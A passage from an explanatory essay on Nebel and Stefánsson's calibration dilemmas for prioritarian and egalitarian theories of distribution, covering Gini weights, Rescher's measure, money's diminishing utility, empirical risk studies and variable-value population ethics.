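They lose the original judgement about Ann and Bob. If these two are the only people, the standard Gini gives them weights of 3 and 1 and strongly favours (50, 50) over (49.1, 51). If they are in the middle of a population of 10,000, their weights are 10,001 and 9,999, and the Gini favours (49.1, 51) because its total is a tenth of a unit higher. Few people who prefer (50, 50) would think to ask how many others there are.

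Buchak's account of overall good suggests a partial answer. She holds that an outcome is always better or worse for a particular group of people, so what is better for a small group may not be better for a larger one that contains it. Equality could then be better for Ann and Bob as a pair, but not for the whole population. That would explain the judgement, but it does not settle what to do if we should be concerned with everyone.

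### Vast inequality as a defence

Egalitarians could instead accept the large-stakes verdicts. They might say that if half the population would end up 10²²⁹ units above the other half, the inequality is so vast that it outweighs the gain in total welfare.

Nebel and Stefánsson reply that most egalitarians cannot say this, because they reject levelling down. Every weight in the generalized Gini family is positive, so an outcome always improves if some people gain and nobody loses, however much inequality results. Suppose 5,000 people stay at w and the other 5,000 rise by 10²²⁹ units. This is better than everyone staying at w. If the first 5,000 then lose 2 units each, the outcome is supposed to become worse than everyone staying at w. But the gap has grown by only a negligible proportion, so its size cannot explain the change.

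The egalitarian can consistently say that the gains have some weight but less than the 2 lost units. But that only restates how little the better off count, which is what seemed absurd. In any case, Buchak could not appeal to the badness of inequality.

### Looking at the distribution as a whole

The theorem relies on a limited kind of separability that rank-weighted theories satisfy. Under these theories, we can ignore people whom a change does not affect, provided that everyone keeps their place in the ranking. Some egalitarians may want to reject even this limited separability and measure inequality as a feature of the whole distribution.

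The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a simple egalitarian view in 1966. On this view, the value of a distribution is its average welfare minus x times its standard deviation, a common measure of how far people are from the average. A larger x gives equality more weight, and Rescher chose ½.

Nebel and Stefánsson test it with four people. Ann and Bob are at w, and Cat and Dan are at w + 100. A change would raise Ann by 1 and lower Bob by 0.99. The average rises by 0.0025 and the standard deviation by about 0.00245, so we should oppose the change only if x is more than about 1.02. But now suppose that all four start at the same level, and that two could gain a million units each while the other two lose 1. The average rises by 499,999.5 and the standard deviation by 500,000.5, so anyone with x above about 1.00 must oppose this as well. (Nebel and Stefánsson give the thresholds as 0.88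 and 0.87, because they use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger. The conclusion is the same.)

If Ann and Bob were alone, an egalitarian would need an x of only just over 0.005 to oppose the small change. But Cat and Dan are much better off, which makes the distribution so unequal that a small gap between Ann and Bob barely affects overall inequality. The egalitarian therefore needs an x about 200 times as large, which gives equality so much weight that it outweighs enormous gains elsewhere.

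Moderate egalitarians have a separate reason to reject such a high value. If x is above 1 and everyone starts out equal, a gain to half the people makes things worse overall even though nobody loses. Moderate egalitarians must therefore keep x at 1 or below and accept the small inequality between Ann and Bob. With Rescher's own value of ½, a loss to half the population is worthwhile if the other half gains more than three times as much, as with the standard Gini.

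Standard deviation is a crude measure of inequality, but a more plausible one leads to a similar problem. We can add up the differences in welfare between every pair of people, multiply the sum by x and subtract the result from total welfare. We then oppose the same small change between Ann and Bob only if x is above about 0.005. Nebel and Stefánsson show that, with x at that value, it is better for 2,000 people to remain equal than for half of them to gain a million units each while the others lose 1.

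Part of the problem is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the population, while total welfare grows only in proportion to it. We could correct for this by dividing the sum of the differences by the number of people. With x = 1, this is the standard Gini again. In Buchak's example the differences add up to 400, so the corrected value is 600 − 400/3, or about 467, which is a third of the 1,400 that her weights gave. The corrected measure therefore has sensible implications for large stakes, but it again allows small inequalities between neighbours in a large population.

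None of this is a general impossibility proof. Nebel and Stefánsson suspect that a concern for inequality as a feature of whole distributions does not best explain our aversion to small inequalities. But they leave open whether some other measure could capture that aversion without extreme verdicts about large inequalities.

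## Which judgement should go, and does utilitarianism gain?

The theorems imply that three claims cannot all be true: the small preference for equality is reasonable, the large-stakes verdicts that follow from it are unreasonable, and one of the theories in question is correct. Nebel and Stefánsson consider giving up each claim. In the abstract of their 2021 working paper, they called all the options "unpalatable".

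### Looking for another theory

Nebel and Stefánsson hope that both judgements are right and the theories are wrong. They regard rejecting the judgements as "a desperate last resort". The case for keeping the judgements is that they came before the theories. Prioritarians wanted to capture a concern for the worse off, and adding up values of f is only one way to make that concern precise. If the formula cannot accommodate two judgements that many people with this concern share, it is natural to reject the formula.

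It is harder to say what should replace it. *Prioritarianism* (Adler and Holtug 2019), a defence of the view published before the dilemmas, lists the conditions that characterise the view. These include the Pigou-Dalton condition, continuity, separability, strong Pareto (a gain to someone with no loss to anyone is an improvement) and anonymity (it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare). With three or more people, these conditions together require summing a concave f of each person's welfare, so anyone who wants a different formula must drop at least one of them.

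Few people would want to drop Pareto, anonymity or continuity, and dropping Pigou-Dalton would mean giving up much of the concern for the worse off. That leaves separability, the condition that unaffected people cannot change the ranking. Egalitarians already reject it, but the egalitarian theories that Nebel and Stefánsson tested also have problems. Nebel and Stefánsson are therefore "somewhat pessimistic" about rejecting separability, and expect that a theory that avoids these dilemmas may face others or be implausible in some other way.

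In the 2021 lecture, Stefánsson mentioned a more limited escape for egalitarians, who might use a separate ranking for each society or generation. Their attitudes to inequality within a society would then not settle how they should trade off a present generation against a future one. Prioritarians can hardly say this, because on their view it doesn't matter whether the other people are neighbours or descendants. The escape doesn't help egalitarians much either, because the theorem for egalitarians already gives absurd results for 10,000 people, who could all live in one town.

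Waiting for a better theory also has a practical drawback. Stefánsson argues that we need some general framework to compare global priorities rationally, and that those in use are mostly utilitarian, prioritarian or of the Gini type. Without a framework, we would have to rely on intuition about each case.

### Accepting the extreme verdicts

Someone who is very sure of the small preference could conclude from the theorems that justice demands more than we thought. The large-stakes verdicts are surprising, but so are many consequences of principles that people accept. Nebel and Stefánsson reply that anyone comfortable with such demands might as well accept leximin. They think it is unstable to accept these verdicts while rejecting leximin as too extreme, especially since defenders of prioritarianism and egalitarianism often present their theories as the moderate alternative.

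This comparison is somewhat unfair to prioritarians. An exponential function with a just above 0.111 is enough to give the preference about Ann and Bob at every level. With that function, if everyone starts at the same level, no gain to one person can outweigh another's loss of 8 units, but gains of 12 units to each of two people can. Leximin would not allow the loss however many people gained. A prioritarian can therefore accept the verdict about equal numbers and still let modest benefits to a few people outweigh a serious loss to one. Stronger preferences in small-stakes cases leave less room for this, as in the case where one person's loss of 8 outweighs any gains to 99 others.

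The comparison fits egalitarians better. If they have the small preference for every pair of neighbours among 10,000 people, with a loss of 0.9 and a gain of 1, they give the worst-off 100 more than 99.99% of the total weight.

Stefánsson also expected this option to be unpopular among effective altruists, many of whom want humanity to survive partly because future people might have extremely good lives. If no amount of later happiness could justify a modest sacrifice now, the prospect of such lives would be a much weaker reason to protect the future.

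### Giving up the small preference

Prioritarians who take the third option can still give substantial priority to the worse off. Suppose two people each have 50 units, and a change would harm one and benefit the other. The table shows how large the benefit must be, on two prioritarian views, to justify the harm.

| Loss to one person | Gain needed with f(w) = √w | Gain needed with f(w) = −1/w |
|---|---|---|
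| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 8.7 | 11.8 |
| 20 | 25.1 | 100 |
| 24 | 31.8 | 600 |

In the first row both views are almost utilitarian, but by the last row −1/w is very far from it. This pattern makes sense because, on the priority view, Ann's claim is stronger than Bob's only to the extent that she is worse off. When one has 49.1 and the other 51, their claims differ little in strength. Someone who feels strongly about the gap itself may be responding to how the two compare, which is an egalitarian concern.

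Nebel and Stefánsson acknowledge that this option allows some priority for the worse off. But if the small preference is unreasonable, they would "place [their] bets on utilitarianism". They reason that if any priority were justified, it would have seemed reasonable to give up a tenth of a unit of total welfare for equality between two people.

This doesn't follow from the theorems, and it seems too quick as an argument about evidence. The small preference concerns people who are almost equally well off, but much of the intuitive case for priority concerns larger gaps in well-being. Suppose we can give 1 unit to someone at 10 or 1.1 units to someone at 90. Utilitarians must choose the second, because the total is higher. A prioritarian who values well-being w at −1/w counts the first benefit more than 60 times as much as the second. Prioritarians can therefore reject every small preference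 in the dilemmas and still disagree sharply with utilitarians about this choice.

Prioritarians can also accept slightly lower total well-being for the sake of equality. Stefánsson compared (105, 95) with a distribution in which both people have slightly less than 100. With −1/w, the equal distribution is better as long as each person has more than 99.75. Stefánsson said in the lecture that preferring equality here leads to extreme attitudes at larger stakes, even if we prefer it only when the reduction in the total is very small. That claim is too strong, because every strictly concave function favours equality if the reduction is small enough. This includes the square root, on which a large enough gain can outweigh any loss.

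Accepting utilitarianism in response to the dilemmas therefore makes most sense for someone who doubted it mainly because of how it treats small inequalities between people who are almost equally well off. For anyone else, the dilemmas remove one argument against utilitarianism but don't answer the others.

### The same problem with money

Utilitarians do not object to unequal welfare as such, but they usually object to large inequalities of wealth, because money has diminishing marginal utility. In Stefánsson's example, $100 might buy a poor student a nice evening but would make little or no difference to Bill Gates. Moving money from rich to poor therefore tends to raise total welfare. Some utilitarians also use diminishing marginal utility to explain away the intuition that unequal welfare is bad.

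Nebel and Stefánsson point out that the prioritarian theorem also applies to utilitarianism, with dollars in place of welfare and the utility of money in place of f. Suppose a utilitarian would refuse to let one person gain $1,000 if another lost $500, whenever both start with the same wealth of up to $100,000. If the only reason is diminishing marginal utility, the utilitarian must also think it better for two people to have $75,000 each than for one to have $67,000 and the other $17 trillion. Losing $8,000 would then have to lower one person's welfare by more than becoming over 200 million times richer would raise the other's.

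Utilitarians can avoid this by making the more ordinary assumption that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of welfare. If both people have $75,000, a utilitarian would then refuse the $1,000 gain to one only if the other lost more than about $987, and would accept an $8,000 loss to one if the other gained about $9,000. The assumption still supports strong opposition to large inequalities, since an extra $1,000 does about 95 times as much good for someone with $10,000 as for someone with $1 million. Diminishing marginal utility can thus explain why large gaps in wealth are bad, but not why many people object to small ones.

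Utilitarians might reply that welfare stops rising at some level of wealth, so that most of the $17 trillion is worthless to its owner, but that level would have to be not far above $75,000. Nebel and Stefánsson cite Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton's finding that people's evaluations of their lives kept improving with income up to at least $120,000 a year. Someone with that income will usually have far more than $75,000 to spend over a lifetime, so the finding counts even more heavily against such a low limit.

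Another reply is that a person with $17 trillion would have dangerous political power. Stefánsson agrees that this might make equality better, but says that it is a different explanation from diminishing marginal utility, which concerns what each extra dollar does for Ann and for Bob separately. Political power depends on how rich Ann is compared with everyone else. It also cannot explain the original preference, because nobody can dominate a society with an extra $1,000.

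Envy can better explain a preference for equality when the gaps are small. If Bob resents Ann's extra $1,000, or feels unjustly treated, total welfare may fall even though total wealth rises. Nebel and Stefánsson grant that this may sometimes happen, but suspect that utilitarians should still accept most of the small trade-offs. The explanation also depends on the two people knowing about each other's wealth, so it gives no reason to prefer equality between strangers who never find out. And it does not apply to the original cases about welfare, where the numbers already include any harm from envy.

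Some utilitarians, including the philosopher John Broome, hold that inequality is itself bad for people. They could maximise total welfare and still recommend an egalitarian distribution of some other good, such as income, or welfare before counting the harm of inequality. But if they use a generalized Gini formula for that good, the egalitarian theorem applies to it.

None of this shows that utilitarianism ranks distributions wrongly. A utilitarian can do without the small preference about money and say that small gaps matter less than people think. Nebel and Stefánsson are inclined to say this if utilitarianism is true, and they stress that one can still object strongly to much larger inequalities. The utilitarian does lose a simple explanation of why we dislike inequality. But prioritarians can likewise say that small gaps in welfare matter less than people think. If a utilitarian may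 dismiss our reaction to a gap of $1,500, it is hard to see why a prioritarian may not dismiss our reaction to a gap of 1.9 happy years.

### How far can we trust the judgements?

One doubt is that nobody has a clear idea of a life containing a million very happy years, let alone 10²²⁹, so our reaction to such cases may be worthless. Nebel and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but the problem also arises with smaller numbers. If no gain can make up for a loss of 8 units, a gain of 40 cannot either. A prioritarian with the preference about Ann and Bob at every level must therefore prefer two lives of 50 happy years to one of 42 and one of 90, and that comparison is easy enough to imagine.

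The small preference is open to a similar doubt. The inequalities people meet in politics and daily life are often large, and we may carry our attitude to them over to cases where it makes little sense. That would explain why the preference feels so natural, but give us no reason to trust it.

A sceptic could go further and distrust all intuitions about amounts of welfare. Nebel and Stefánsson answer that this would be a problem for prioritarians and egalitarians, because their theories leave the degree of priority to judgement. If judgement is unreliable here, no particular degree is justified and the theories give little practical guidance. Even if we can explain away some of the intuitions, they remain jointly inconsistent with the theories.

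There is some evidence that ordinary people are cautious at small stakes but bold at large ones, although it concerns gambles. Lipman and Attema (2019), in *Rabin's paradox for health outcomes*, gave 201 business students in the Netherlands six hypothetical scenarios, three about their own remaining hours of life and three about society, with outcomes such as deaths in an epidemic. In each scenario, the students could accept or refuse an even chance of gaining 11 units or losing 10, and then an even chance of gaining 10,000 or losing 100. By Rabin's theorem, an expected-utility maximiser who refuses the first gamble at every starting level must also refuse the second.

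Depending on the scenario, between 43% and 64% of the students refused the small gamble and accepted the large one. They chose this combination more often in the scenarios about society (358 of 632 times). Only 19 students never chose it, and 27 chose it in all six scenarios. On average, 13% refused both gambles in the scenarios about their own lives and 15% in those about society.

These answers do not show what the students thought about inequality. Even the societal gambles concern how many people die or how many healthy years a population gains, not how well off people are compared with one another. The students also faced each gamble from only one starting point, so Lipman and Attema had to assume that they would refuse the small gamble from other starting points too. But the study suggests that non-philosophers face the conflict too, and that a minority may accept the extreme side of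 it.

Lipman and Attema find it hard to justify refusing the large gamble and suggest that some students may have preferred not to act when action could do harm. The same reluctance could affect judgements about distribution if people imagine taking 0.9 units from Ann to give Bob 1.

Loss aversion could have a similar effect. In *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (2019), Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues used experiments to separate the possible causes of caution about small gambles, and Lipman and Attema cite their results as support for loss aversion. However, Nebel and Stefánsson first present the small choice without any loss. Ann starts 0.9 units below Bob, and we can either bring Ann up to Bob's level or give Bob one more unit. If people still favour Ann in this case, neither loss aversion nor a reluctance to harm can fully explain their judgement.

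Mulligan, Baid and colleagues (2024), in *Risk preferences over health*, estimated how people in a nationally representative US sample value health-related quality of life under risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, people sought risk below about 0.485 and avoided it above that level. They were most cautious at perfect health, where their coefficient of relative risk aversion was 4.51. This coefficient corresponds to γ in an Atkinson function. We need not judge inequality as we judge risk, but if we did, even the highest value would be below the 5.3 needed to refuse a 1% gain to one person because another would lose 0.95%. At low levels of quality of life, f would curve upward, so benefits to the slightly better off would count for more, which no prioritarian accepts.

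### Calibrating theories about population size

A search found no published reply from Matthew Adler or other prioritarians to the dilemmas. Adler commented on the paper, and Nebel and Stefánsson credit him with emphasising the point about limits on moral value. Stefánsson and the economist Dean Spears have since applied the method to a different part of ethics.

Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, consider how to compare populations of different sizes. If more total welfare is always better, any population of very well-off people is worse than a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Ranking populations by average welfare avoids it, but adding an excellent life can then make things worse merely because other people's lives are even better.

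Variable-value views are a compromise. One of them multiplies average welfare by a function of the number of people n,

f(n) = 1 − e^(−n/α).

For small populations, f grows almost in proportion to n, so the view behaves like total utilitarianism. For very large populations, f is close to 1, and only the average matters. The positive number α determines how soon the change happens.

To find a plausible value for α, Spears and Stefánsson ask whether adding one more life like that of a happy professor in a rich country today would make the world worse. They expect most readers to say no, even if humanity has a long and wonderful future. In their example, 120 billion past people have an average welfare of 1, a billion people with excellent lives by present standards have 2, and a trillion future people have 10. Adding a life at 2 avoids making this population worse only if α is at least about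 2.3 trillion.

Spears and Stefánsson then compare 10 billion very well-off people with a larger population whose members each have only 1% as much welfare. Total utilitarians prefer the larger population once it exceeds 1 trillion people. On the variable-value view with the calibrated α, the larger population is better once it exceeds 1.3 trillion. They conclude that anyone who finds the total utilitarian verdict repugnant should find the variable-value verdict repugnant too. They do not think that a theory has to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and they suggest that it may be time to accept it.

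However, the similarity to total utilitarianism depends on the 1% figure. If people in the larger population had 0.5% as much welfare, total utilitarians would require 2 trillion of them and the calibrated view about 4.5 trillion. At 0.4%, no number would be enough on the calibrated view, because f can never exceed 1. A defender of the view could say that lives barely worth living have at most 0.4% as much welfare as very good ones, in which case the view still avoids the comparison that troubled Parfit.

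Spears and Stefánsson acknowledge another defence, which is to limit how much any one person's welfare can contribute to the value of a population. The wonderful future lives would then count for little more than the professor's, and adding the professor would lower the average less. But enormous gains to people who are already very well off would add almost no value, much as they would if prioritarians defended their view by limiting moral value.

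The second view they calibrate weights people by rank, as the generalized Gini family does. Each person's weight is β times that of the next worse-off person, where β is between 0 and 1. For the professor's life not to make things worse, β must be at least 0.999999999999777, and the larger population is then better once it reaches 1.13 trillion people. But the small preference between neighbours in the ranking requires β to be below 0.9 when the loss is 0.9 and the gain is 1, and below 0.99 even when the loss is 0.99. Someone who holds this view and thinks the professor's life doesn't make things worse must therefore give up the small preference or explain it by a sharply curved function of welfare, which brings back the prioritarian's dilemma.
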